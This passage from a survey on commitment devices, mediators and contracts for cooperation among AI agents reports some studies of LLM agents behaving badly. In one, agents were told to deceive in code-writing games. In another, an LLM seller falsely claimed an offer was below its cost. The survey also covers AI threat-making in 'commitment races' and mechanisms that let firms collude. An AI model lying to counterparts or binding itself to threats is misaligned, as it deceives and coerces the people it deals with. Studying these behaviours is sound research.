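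With the delivery firms' payoffs, a flexible lawyer earns a client 2 against another flexible lawyer, 1 against a tough one, and 3 against a spouse who has no lawyer and cooperates. These are the same payoffs as delegating to the mediator in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, and hiring a flexible lawyer is likewise the weakly dominant choice. But the two lawyers work for different people and only need to recognize each other's type, so neither client has to trust a common third party.

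Kalai and colleagues prove that any two-agent game has a set of possible commitments that can produce every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each agent at least its minimax payoff. Repeated play supports the same payoffs, but with these commitments the agents need to play only once. Either agent can also refuse to commit and play the original game.

Their theorem covers outcomes that require a lottery, which Tennenholtz's does not. A lottery is useful in the technology market described earlier, where one firm got 5 and the other 1 if they chose differently, because it can decide which firm gets the better role. Each firm could submit a secret number between 0 and 1, and the contract would add the two and drop any whole part of the sum. If the result is below one half, A gets the better technology; otherwise B does. As long as one firm picks its number at random, the other's choice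 has no effect on the odds. Each firm gets 3 on average, and no third party has to run the lottery.

The numbers must stay secret until both have been submitted, and cryptography can replace sealed envelopes for this purpose. In a simpler lottery, each agent publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Under standard assumptions, others cannot feasibly work out which, but the agent can later prove it by revealing the factors.

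*A commitment folk theorem* shows what is possible, and Kalai and colleagues concede that their devices may not be natural. The agents also have to settle on one of many possible equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Cheap talk is useful because both sides want to agree on something. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to agents with private information, and gives examples in which they reach an efficient outcome only if each can set conditions on revealing what it knows.

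### Language models as readers and writers of code

These results remained mostly theoretical for two decades because few programs could make sense of unfamiliar code, but language models can. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

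OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% accuracy when comments and revealing class names were removed and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Reasoning step by step greatly helped other models, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40% to 80%. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

The models tested are now well behind the best available, so these scores probably understate what current agents could do. But the question was easier than the one an agent faces. An agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to know how the other program would respond if the agent defected. A program that always cooperates and one that punishes defection behave identically towards an opponent that never defects.

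Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, after which each agent saw the other's code and could rewrite its own. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents, and agents of every type generally earned the most against the honest ones. The honest agents lost a little to the others.

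The researchers also estimated which types of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximized their payoff took over.

These experiments provide limited evidence about program equilibrium. The programs could read each other's code while they played, but they did so mostly in the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition. A one-shot game would better test whether language models can cooperate by reading code.

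*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposed using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code. Such an interpreter can handle programs that differ in wording or language, where Tennenholtz's text comparison would have failed. But a program's author could write code to mislead the interpreter.

### Smart contracts, deposits and secure hardware

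Agents that can read each other's code still need to know that that code will run as written. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain under common rules. The contract can hold money and pay it out according to its code, and normally neither party can stop or change it alone.

Suppose the delivery firms each lock a deposit of 2 in a smart contract that gives a defector's deposit to the other firm. The deposit is more than either firm could gain by defecting. Unlike an ordinary fine, it does not have to be collected from an unwilling debtor, because the contract already holds it.

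This works well if the promise concerns something on the blockchain, such as making a payment by noon. But the contract cannot check whether A's traffic data arrived or were accurate. Someone has to report that, and the contract will act on a false report just as it would on a true one. The firms may then need to trust whoever makes the report, which is much the same problem they had with a coordinator. CT-Bench's code-like contracts avoided this problem because the program that enforced them also ran the game and had access to every move.

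Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem with the cars at the junction. A car that should go cautiously gains 1 by going fast, so it would obey if it had credibly committed to destroy more than 1 of its own payoff whenever it disobeyed. But its owner might modify the car to misread "cautious" as "fast". The car would then go fast even though its commitment remained intact.

Blockchains have middlemen too. Whoever decides the order in which transactions take effect can see other agents' transactions in advance. If an agent is about to buy an asset and push up its price, the middleman can buy first and sell at the higher price. Sun and colleagues describe this strategy, called front-running, as common on real blockchains. Agents may also try to stop rivals' commitments from reaching the system by blocking their messages. Smart contracts limit what a middleman can do to an agreement once it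 is in force, but they don't remove middlemen.

There are two ways to make sure that a program ran correctly. One is a cryptographic proof, which anyone can check without repeating the whole computation. In 2023, neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, ran 10 to 20 times slower when they had to produce such proofs. The other way, which is more common and takes less computation, is to assume that everyone is honest, watch for breaches and take the deposit of anyone caught.

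Deposits fail when a breach is worth more than the penalty. A deposit of 2 deters an agent that usually gains 1 by cheating, but it won't deter the same agent from taking a once-a-year chance to gain 100. Sun and colleagues cite an April 2023 incident in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss. A larger deposit would help, but it would tie up more of the agents' money.

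Secure hardware can also show which program is running. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement that identifies it. Two agents could use such chips to play Tennenholtz's game without sharing a computer, but they would have to trust the chips' manufacturer instead. Like a smart contract, the chip also cannot verify that information from outside is true.

### Replacing a mediator with messages

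In some cases, agents can do a coordinator's work themselves by exchanging messages. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) studies coordinators that collect private information and send back results or advice. Suppose several rival firms want to know their average cost without revealing their own costs to each other. They could each tell an auditor, or they could use a cryptographic procedure that computes the average from encoded pieces of their data.

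Secret sharing is the basic tool. One way to split the secret number 7 between two agents is to choose a line that equals 7 at *x* = 0, such as 7 + 3*x*. One agent gets the line's value at *x* = 1, which is 10, and the other gets its value at *x* = 2, which is 13. Neither agent can find the secret alone, because many lines pass through a single point, but together they can reconstruct the line and calculate its value at 0, which is 7.

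The difficulty comes at the last step. If A sends its piece and B doesn't, only B learns the secret. Suppose an agent gets 3 if it alone learns the secret, 2 if both do, and 1 if neither does. Each agent would then rather withhold its piece.

The solution is for the agents to exchange pieces over several rounds, many of which may be decoys. In each round the pieces encode the real secret with probability α and a dummy value otherwise, and neither agent can tell which until both have sent their pieces. An agent that withholds its piece learns the secret alone with probability α. Otherwise it learns nothing, and the other agent stops for good. Withholding therefore has an average payoff of 3α + (1 − α), which is no more than the honest payoff of 2 if α is at most ½. As in repeated play, the agents stay honest because they never know whether this is the last round. At α = ½, the procedure takes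 two rounds on average.

Larger groups also have to cope with agents that collude or malfunction. Let *n* be the number of agents, *k* the number that may collude for gain, and *t* the number that may do anything, whether through error, malice or unusual goals. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) sets out how large *n* must be. The table includes the smallest group that can tolerate one agent of each kind.

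| *n* must be greater than | Smallest group if *k* = 1 and *t* = 1 | What the agents need besides private messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 | Nothing |
| 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 | A joint punishment and knowledge of each other's payoffs |
| 2*k* + 2*t* | 5 | A way to broadcast to everyone |
| *k* + 3*t* | 5 | Cryptography |
| *k* + *t* | 3 | Cryptography and a trusted directory of the agents' keys |

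A joint punishment is a plan that the other agents can follow to leave everyone worse off than if nobody had deviated. In the last three rows, an agent may still gain a very small amount by deviating. For each of the first four rows, the 2007 paper proves that smaller groups cannot always use the listed tools to replace a mediator, though they can in some games.

These results assume that messages arrive on time. If delays are unpredictable, groups may have to be larger. One result in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) requires *n* to exceed 3*k* + 4*t*, so a group needs at least eight agents to tolerate one of each kind.

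With a key directory, three agents can do what would otherwise take at least five, but Abraham and colleagues admit that the agents must then trust the directory instead of the mediator. They argue that the directory may still be easier to trust, and more practical than hiring a new mediator for each new group of agents.

Agents who exchange messages with each other can replace only the communication a mediator provides. The mediator in these theorems never acts for the agents or takes their money, and they still choose their own actions after hearing its advice. Two agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma would follow the procedure and then defect. To cooperate, they would need readable code, a deposit or some other device that changes their options or payoffs.

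### Threats and races to commit

Agents that can easily bind themselves to keep promises can also bind themselves to carry out threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI systems may find themselves in many situations like this.

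Suppose two agents can share 10 if they agree how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. If A commits to accept no less than 9, B does best to take 1. B would have done better by making the same demand first. Both therefore have a reason to commit early, before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other. If both commit to 9 without knowing what the other has done, neither can back down and both get nothing.

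Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean before learning of the other agent's commitment, not earlier in time. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it. Reading another agent's code can therefore be a disadvantage, although program equilibrium depends on it.

Two agents that both intend to be fair can still clash. Each might commit to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they might calculate fairness by different formulas. Each would then see the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and both would have to carry out their punishments.

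Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might make extreme threats and fight ruinous battles over them, even though people seldom do. He says people cannot easily bind themselves to terrible actions, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. Some systems may also be so powerful that others can't retaliate, or may not care about their reputation. He holds these views tentatively and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

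*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit, because each can refuse to look at the other's commitment until it has made its own. To limit the damage if their demands overlap, the post suggests penalties that grow with the size of the overlap.

Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each commits to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small disagreement wastes only 6% of the pie. The extra half point discourages greed, because without it an agent could raise its demand to 70% and still keep 49%, the same as if it had demanded 51%. The extra penalty would leave that agent with 28% and the other with 9%.

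The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might decide to give in to any opponent that had bound itself without knowing the agent would give in, reasoning that it cannot have encouraged that opponent. But if many agents reason this way, being stubborn becomes advantageous again and the race resumes. The author now claims only that the penalties can stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster. A commenter on the post proposes another defence, in which agents refuse unfair offers even when refusing leaves them worse off, so that fewer agents gain by making such offers.

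None of these arguments rests on experiments, and both sides assume systems that can predict each other very accurately. But the basic worry also applies to much simpler agents, and how serious it is depends on the form of the commitment. An agent can publish a threatening program without anyone's permission. A contract that takes effect only when both parties sign is much harder to use to make threats, because the victim would not sign it, although two agents could still sign a contract that threatens a third.

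## Whether everyone joins, and who else is affected

Most of the examples so far have involved two agents, so any agreement included everyone. In a larger group, some agents can make an agreement that others don't join, and those others may still gain or lose from it. Economists call this effect an externality.

In the three-player game that Tewolde and colleagues use, each agent starts with 1 and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all three agents share it equally, including any that contributed nothing.

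| Agents that contribute | Each contributor gets | Each other agent gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

An agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets 0.5 back, so it always loses 0.5, but each of the others gains 0.5. Suppose A and B sign a pact to contribute. They get 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed, while C gets 2. The pact raises the total by 1, and all of that gain goes to C.

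Now suppose a contract obliges its members to contribute but takes effect only if all three agents sign. If A and B have signed, C gets 1.5 by signing and 1 by refusing, so it signs. The same reasoning applies to A and B. If the contract needed only two signatures, C would get 2 by refusing once A and B had signed, so each agent would prefer to let the other two sign.

### When the others would go ahead anyway

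A contract that needs all three signatures works only if A and B would give up once C refused. In this game they would, because a pact between two gains them nothing. But in the common-pot game from the mediator experiments, where the pot doubles, A and B still gain 1/3 each if they contribute without C. C then gains 4/3, compared with 1 if all three contribute. A and B's threat to call everything off is therefore not credible, and C can refuse, expecting them to replace the three-way contract with one between themselves.

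A central coordinator could make the threat credible by refusing to enforce any smaller contract. It would have to keep refusing even when A and B asked it to enforce one, and a coordinator that charged a fee for each contract would have an incentive to agree.

The Coase theorem in economics holds that people who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that the theorem overlooks a step that voluntary bargaining requires, in which agents first decide separately whether to take part. Only those that join then bargain. In their simple model of a public good, the outcome ranges from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

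The game with the doubled pot shows how this can happen. Suppose the three agents decide at the same time whether to take part, and those that do then act in their joint interest. In one kind of equilibrium, two take part and the third free-rides, but the agents need some way of knowing which of them will stay out. If all three behave alike, each takes part with probability 2/3, because joining and staying out then give the same expected gain. All three take part only 30% of the time. About 26% of the time, fewer than two do, and nobody contributes. Each agent gains 0.59 on average, compared with 1 if all three took part.

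Dixit and Olson also find that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. These costs are a particular problem for large groups if everyone must sign. Suppose a deal among 30 agents would gain each of them 0.5, but negotiating costs each 0.05 even if the deal fails. An agent that thinks each of the others is 90% likely to sign estimates a less than 5% chance that all 29 will. Its expected gain from the deal is about 0.02, which is less than the cost of negotiating, so it stays out.

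People do somewhat better than this theory predicts. Hong and Lim (2016) ran Dixit and Olson's game as an experiment in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but voluntary participation did less harm than expected, especially with more players. Models of treaties predict less cooperation. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), countries can join and leave an agreement, and if leaving costs nothing, no stable agreement has more than two members.

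### One organizer with an offer for everyone

The outcome also depends on who may offer what to whom. In the model in *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999), one party makes all the offers. The agents can only accept or reject them, and cannot make deals with one another.

Suppose an organizer offers each of the three agents in the original game, where the pot grows by half, a separate contract to contribute. An agent loses 0.5 by contributing whatever the others do, so each wants at least 0.5 to sign. The organizer would have to spend 1.5 and get nothing back. If it instead makes a single offer that lapses unless all three accept, each agent gains 0.5 by accepting. The organizer can then charge each of them almost 0.5 and earn nearly 1.5 for arranging the same contributions.

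Segal proves a general version of this result. An organizer that can set any conditions will choose the outcome with the highest total payoff and threaten anyone who refuses with the worst outcome it can arrange. The organizer takes nearly all the gain, as in the theorem about a single proposer of formal contracts.

Making a separate offer to each agent leads to too little cooperation when the agreement benefits agents that refuse it, and too much when it harms them. Separate offers work well if an agent that refuses does equally well whatever the others do. A platform can sometimes arrange this by shutting out non-members. For example, if only firms that upload traffic data can see the shared map, a firm that refuses gains nothing from the others' uploads, so the platform can sign up firms one at a time.

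Offers that need everyone's consent are more likely to fail in large groups. Suppose each agent's acceptance has a 1% chance of getting lost. A deal among three agents goes through 97% of the time, but one among 300 goes through only about 5% of the time. The organizer could allow for some missing acceptances, but then agents can leave it to others to accept. With 30,000 agents and the same 1% loss, one agent's acceptance changes the outcome at most about 2% of the time, wherever the organizer sets the threshold. Segal proves that free-riding returns as the group grows, even if each message becomes more reliable, provided the expected number of lost messages keeps rising.

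### Offers from anyone to anyone

Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000) models a game without an organizer. Before the game starts, all the agents can simultaneously promise payments to one another, and the payments can depend on everything that anyone does. A promise binds the agent that makes it, and nobody else has to consent.

With two agents, such freedom often fails to solve social dilemmas. Jackson and Wilkie give this example, with A's payoff listed first in the table.

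| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each promises the other 2 for contributing, neither loses by contributing, and both can end up with 2. But A can do better by instead offering B slightly more than 1 for every contribution that either of them makes. A would then have to pay B for A's own contribution, so A clearly won't contribute. B still contributes, because the payment just covers its loss of 1, and A ends up with almost 3.

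B could use the same trick. Each agent can hold out for almost 3, but their payoffs add up to at most 4, so no stable set of promises leads both to contribute. This result depends on the exact payoffs. In the delivery firms' dilemma, the same trick earns a firm only about 2, which is what it gets when both cooperate, so promises can sustain cooperation there.

With three or more agents, promises become much more effective. In the three-agent public good, each agent can promise a large payment to both of the others if they contribute and it does not. With only two agents, the partner can cancel such a promise by offering to hand the money back, but with three, B would have to refund both of A's payments after receiving only one. Jackson and Wilkie prove that promises can then support any outcome that leaves every agent at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. All three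 agents contributing is such an outcome, since each gets 1.5 instead of 1. It also remains possible that no one contributes.

This is the strongest theoretical case for letting a group negotiate without a coordinator, but it assumes that agents do not form alliances. If B and C act together, they can cancel A's promise, which brings back the difficulties of the two-agent case. Agents that are free to negotiate with everyone would presumably also be free to form such alliances.

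In the same theory, two agents can get the benefit of a third by adding one that takes no action in the game and only collects a payment if either breaks its word. Jackson and Wilkie also suggest contracts that rule out any further contracts between the same parties, so that nobody can undo the original deal with a new offer. This would require someone to refuse to enforce the later offers.

Narrower rules about who may pay whom can make outcomes less efficient. *The Formation of Networks with Side Payments* (Bloch and Jackson, 2004) shows that if agents can pay only for links they are part of, inefficient networks are often the only equilibria. For example, a data link between A and B might be worth 2 to C but cost A and B 0.5 each. C would gladly cover that cost, but the rule prevents it from paying for a link between two other agents.

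### Pledges in small steps

A large promise can change the whole game before anyone has a chance to respond. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, avoid this by making agents commit gradually:

1. Each agent pledges payments for each possible outcome, up to a small cap. It can promise the money to other agents or promise to destroy it.
2. The pledges become public and binding.
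3. The agents vote on whether to hold another round. If they all agree, they return to the first step.
4. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the pledges made so far.

Suppose A and B each choose whether to stay with an old system or switch to a new one. If both stay, they get 0 each. If both switch, A gets 10 and B gets −3. If they choose differently, each gets −2. A should therefore compensate B for switching. In a single round without a cap, A would have no reason to pledge more than about 1, which is just enough to make switching B's best reply if A switches. B would then get −2, which is worse than with no deal.

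With a cap of 1 per round, A can pledge 1 in each of six rounds, after which both switch and get 4 and 3. A keeps pledging because if it pledges too little in any round, B votes to stop and both stay with the old system. The cap protects B because no single round of pledges can change the payoffs enough to make staying a bad choice.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in nearly all games. If a division of the highest total payoff gives every agent more than it gets in some Nash equilibrium of the original game, then gradual pledges with a suitable cap can produce that division as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In Jackson and Wilkie's two-agent example, both agents can now contribute and get 2 each.

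The main condition is that small changes in payoffs must not destroy the starting equilibrium. In one counterexample, an agent makes a tiny first pledge that eliminates an equilibrium worth 5 to each side. This forces both sides into another equilibrium, worth at least 9 to the agent and 2 to its partner.

The theorem shows what agents can achieve, but it doesn't guarantee that they will achieve it. They still have to agree on one of many possible divisions, and Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split, for when they cannot. The result also depends heavily on the rule that pledging ends for everyone once any agent refuses to continue. This prevents the remaining agents from making a smaller deal, as A and B would want to do in the game with the doubled pot after C refused. Geffner and colleagues note that one can view the design as a mediated protocol, in which a mediator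 receives the pledges, ends the rounds and enforces the payments. The mediator does not need to choose the terms or anyone's action.

### How many signatures to require

The theory so far assumes that agents reason ahead. In *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, Flores and Han (2024) ask which joining threshold works best when agents copy successful neighbours instead. They simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, playing in groups of five. Each agent could contribute 1 to its group's pot, which was multiplied by *r* and then shared among all five. The agents used the same eight strategies as in Han's two-agent model, and a commitment took effect only if enough of the group joined.

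Without rewards or fines, most thresholds made little difference. When the threshold was low, agents that stayed out could exploit those that joined, and only non-joiners survived. When it was high, only joiners survived, but many of them broke their word. At a threshold of three out of five, however, joiners and non-joiners coexisted, and agents that cooperated only under certain conditions had an advantage over those that always defected.

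Fines for breaking a commitment worked best at thresholds of four and five. Most agents joined at these thresholds, so those who broke their commitments faced fines more often. When fines were weak, however, intermediate thresholds sustained some cooperation in games where contributing was less rewarding. Requiring every agent to join is therefore not always best for agents that learn by copying.

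At a threshold of five, some cooperation survived even when *r* was only 1.1, so that each contribution of 1 returned 0.22 to the agent that made it. The population cycled. Breakers replaced compliers by exploiting them, then refusers replaced breakers because refusers paid no fines, and then compliers replaced refusers because groups of only compliers cooperated and did well.

Rewards produced high cooperation at every threshold, so an institution that can afford them may not need to choose its threshold carefully. However, as in the two-agent models, the reward money came from outside the group.

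### Getting the first members to join

An institution may never start, even if it would benefit everyone once it was running. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models this with 20 agents. Each can defect, contribute 1 to a common resource, or contribute and also monitor the others. Monitors share a fifth of all contributions, but each loses 0.5 by monitoring. Each monitor raises a defector's expected fine by 0.25.

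If the only contributors are monitors, each gives up 1 to contribute and 0.5 to monitor, and gets back 0.2, for a net loss of 1.3. With five monitors, a defector expects to lose 1.25 in fines, so defecting is slightly better. With six, it expects to lose 1.5, so monitoring is better. The institution needs about six monitors at once, but the first five would each have done better by defecting.

Anagnou and colleagues find that fewer early members are needed if agents overestimate the risk of punishment. Random errors also help, even if agents are as likely to guess too high as too low, because when the true risk is close to zero, an agent can overestimate it by a lot but cannot underestimate it by much. AI agents that estimated risks accurately would lose this help, so a designer would need a more deliberate method, such as paying agents to join.

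Insurance may be cheaper. In *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, Avramopoulos (2016) considers technologies that benefit an adopter only if many others adopt them too. For example, the first network to adopt a more secure system for routing internet traffic spends money without becoming safer. An outside insurer could cover early adopters' losses. In the deal among 30 agents, an insurer could refund each signer's 0.05 whenever the deal failed. Signing would then be safe, and if everyone signed, the insurer would pay nothing. Avramopoulos also proposes an election, which needs no insurer but needs someone to enforce the commitments agents make through it.

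Sometimes the main risk of joining an agreement is being seen to sign it. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) describes a contract that keeps signatures secret until the group meets a set condition, then publishes all the names together. If the group never meets the condition, outsiders see no names, no count and no announcement of failure. A firm could use such a contract to offer to share data, and its rivals would not learn of the offer if too few others were willing. Firms that negotiate directly have to reveal their interest to one another first.

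### Agreements that harm outsiders

Any mechanism that helps agents cooperate can also help them collude. Suppose the three agents in the public-good example are sellers, and "contributing" means producing less so that prices rise. If two of them cut production and the third doesn't, the third sells at the higher price and gets a payoff of 2. Free-riding protects the buyers in this case, and a contract that needs all three signatures removes that protection.

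Similarly, Segal argues that a company trying to buy all its competitors with separate offers may fail, because each owner gains by holding out while the others sell. An offer that takes effect only if every owner accepts can solve this problem, but the resulting merger is efficient only for the companies, not for their customers. Segal notes that "efficient" has no moral weight when a deal affects people outside it.

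Promises between two competitors are sometimes enough to keep prices high. Suppose two firms sell the same product, customers buy from whichever is cheaper, and charging the monopoly price would earn the firms a joint profit of 100. Each firm would get 50, but by charging slightly less it could take nearly all of the 100. Jackson and Wilkie show that the firms can prevent this if each promises to pay the other 50 if it undercuts. Without such promises, competition would drive their profits to zero.

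Promises fail to sustain the monopoly outcome if the firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Suppose the price is 10 minus total output, and production is free. Two competing firms earn about 11.1 each, and a monopoly would earn 25. But one firm could produce 6 and pay the other 4 to produce nothing, which would leave it with 20. Each firm can hold out for 20, so they cannot agree on how to divide the 25. Adding a passive third party to collect payments from a firm that breaks its word makes the monopoly outcome possible again, so the kind of coordinator that helps people provide a public good can also help firms form a cartel.

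Making contracts public can also help some people and harm others. Suppose a manufacturer supplies two shops in the same market. The three would earn the most together if each shop bought 2.5 units and sold them at 5 each. But if the deals are secret, then once the first shop has bought its 2.5 units, the manufacturer and the second shop gain by trading 3.75 units instead of 2.5. The retail price falls to 3.75 per unit, and the first shop's stock sells for a total of 9.4 instead of 12.5. A public register of contracts would protect the first shop, but consumers would pay more.

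A coordinator can also protect agents from harmful bilateral deals. Suppose a seller asks three buyers to promise never to buy from a competitor, and the competitor will enter the market only if at least two buyers have not signed. Competition would be worth 3 to each buyer, and without it the seller earns 2 from each. A buyer that expects the other two to sign will sign for almost nothing, because its refusal alone would not bring the competitor in. The seller can then gain 6 while the buyers miss out on 9. In another equilibrium all three buyers refuse, and a coordinator acting for all of them could steer them to it.

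Whether a coordinator prevents collusion therefore depends on whose interests it serves. A coordinator that sees every contract can refuse those that harm outsiders, whereas two firms dealing directly have no coordinator to stop them. But the coordinator may also profit from collusion. In the market where firms choose their output, a platform with a 10% commission would earn 2.2 if the two firms competed and 2.5 if they acted as a monopoly. Together, the firms would gain about 2.8 before commission from acting as a monopoly, and their customers would lose 9.7.

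## What the agents and the coordinator can know and verify

In most of the examples so far, agents know what a deal is worth to each other and can see whether both have kept it. In practice, an agent's limits are usually private, and often only the two parties know what happened afterwards. A central coordinator can sometimes learn more than the agents can learn from each other, but it may know less than they do.

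### Good trades that agents miss

Suppose an item costs a seller's agent 20 to supply and is worth 50 to a buyer's agent, so a trade would produce a total gain of 30. Each agent knows only its own figure and that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the seller can make a single final offer, it does best to ask for 60, which 40% of buyers would accept. This earns it 40 × 0.4 = 16 on average, compared with 30 × 0.5 = 15 at a price of 50. But this buyer refuses to pay 60, so no trade happens and the gain of 30 is lost.

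In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no way of bargaining fully solves this problem when neither side can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile. Some worthwhile trades must fail if both sides can walk away, each reports its value or cost honestly only when that is in its interest, and nobody adds outside money. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best procedure completes a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, and it captures about 84% of the possible gains.

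The theorem also applies when a central coordinator arranges the trade, unless the coordinator has money to spend. A coordinator with money could ask the buyer for its value and the seller for its cost. If the value is higher, it would charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value. Neither side gains by lying, because its report affects whether they trade but not the price it pays or receives. But in the example, the buyer pays 20 and the seller receives 50, so the coordinator spends 30, which is the entire gain from the trade.

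Language models do lose trades this way. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation in which a seller had a cost of 22.4 and a buyer valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller noted in its private reasoning that this would earn it 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer believed this and raised its offer only to 26, which the seller also refused.

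Rules that make honesty the best strategy don't guarantee honest agents either. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 auctions with each of two models, under rules that gave bidders no reason to misstate what the item was worth to them. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were close to its values. In every auction, the item still went to the bidder that valued it most.

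Private information can also delay agreement. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before allowing for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. They lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains to delay, depending on how heavily the experiment penalized waiting.

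In the same negotiations, the least capable models accepted, 19.2% of the time, contracts that lost one side money, while the most capable never did. A firm can guard against this without a coordinator by having a simple program check each contract against the firm's own costs before its agent signs.

### How a mediator can help without enforcing anything

Some mediators act for agents that delegate to them, while others can only propose terms. Suppose two sides dispute a prize of 10, and fighting over it would destroy 2. Each side is strong with a probability of 60% and weak otherwise, and knows its own strength. If they are equally strong, each expects 4 from a fight. If they differ, the strong side expects 7 and the weak side 1.

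They cannot split the prize equally, because a strong side expects 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2 from fighting, more than the 5 from an equal split. If they instead told each other how strong they are and gave the stronger side 7 and the weaker side 3, weak sides would claim to be strong. This lie would be unprofitable only if two sides that both claim to be strong fought five times out of six, which would mean a fight in 30% of all disputes.

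A mediator can do better by asking each side in private. It proposes the following:

- If both are weak, it always proposes an equal split.
- If they differ, it proposes an equal split one third of the time and otherwise 7 to 3.
- If both are strong, it proposes an equal split four times out of nine and otherwise withdraws, which leaves them to fight.

When a strong side is offered an equal split, there is a one-third chance that its opponent is weak. Fighting is then worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 7 = 5, so the strong side can accept its half of the prize, which is also 5. Weak sides have less reason to lie, because if they are honest they sometimes get half the prize against a strong opponent. The mediator therefore needs fewer fights to keep them honest, and only 20% of disputes now end in a fight.

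*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that in international conflicts, this kind of mediator can do as well as an arbitrator with the power to enforce its decisions, provided that the mediator collects information confidentially. Simple forms of direct communication cannot do as well, because a strong side that learned its opponent was weak would insist on 7.

The mediator still has to keep its promise. When both sides are strong, it has promised to withdraw five times out of nine, although each would prefer an equal split to a fight. If it always proposed the split instead, lying would become profitable again. Its proposals also help only if each side, after hearing the terms, prefers them to its alternative, so they cannot resolve a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

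### Information that helps a mediator and harms direct talks

Erdogan and colleagues compared direct negotiation with a mediator that proposes terms. Their two agents start with different amounts of two resources. Both agents can see these amounts, and each knows how much it values a unit of each resource. At the lowest level of disclosure, an agent is told nothing about the other's values. With coarse disclosure, it is told which resource the other prefers, and with full disclosure, it is told the other's exact values.

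An example with values from the study shows how full disclosure can reduce the total gain from trade. Agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and values each X at 5 and each Y at 95. B has one unit of X and three of Y, and values each X at 55 and each Y at 45. If they exchange three X for three Y, A gains 270 and B gains 30, for a total of 300. But if B knows A's values, it can see that A would still profit from giving three X for one Y. That trade is better for B, which gains 120, but A gains only 80 and the total falls to 200.

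In direct talks, the effect of exact values depended on the model. The table shows the gains each model achieved against a copy of itself, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |

In markets where B had more room to take gains from A, full disclosure led GPT-6 Sol to make more counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total gain. The number rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. Claude Sonnet 5 also made such counteroffers, but knowing the exact values helped it find better trades. Good trades were harder to find with ten resources than with two, and with ten, full disclosure raised the gains of nine of the ten models tested.

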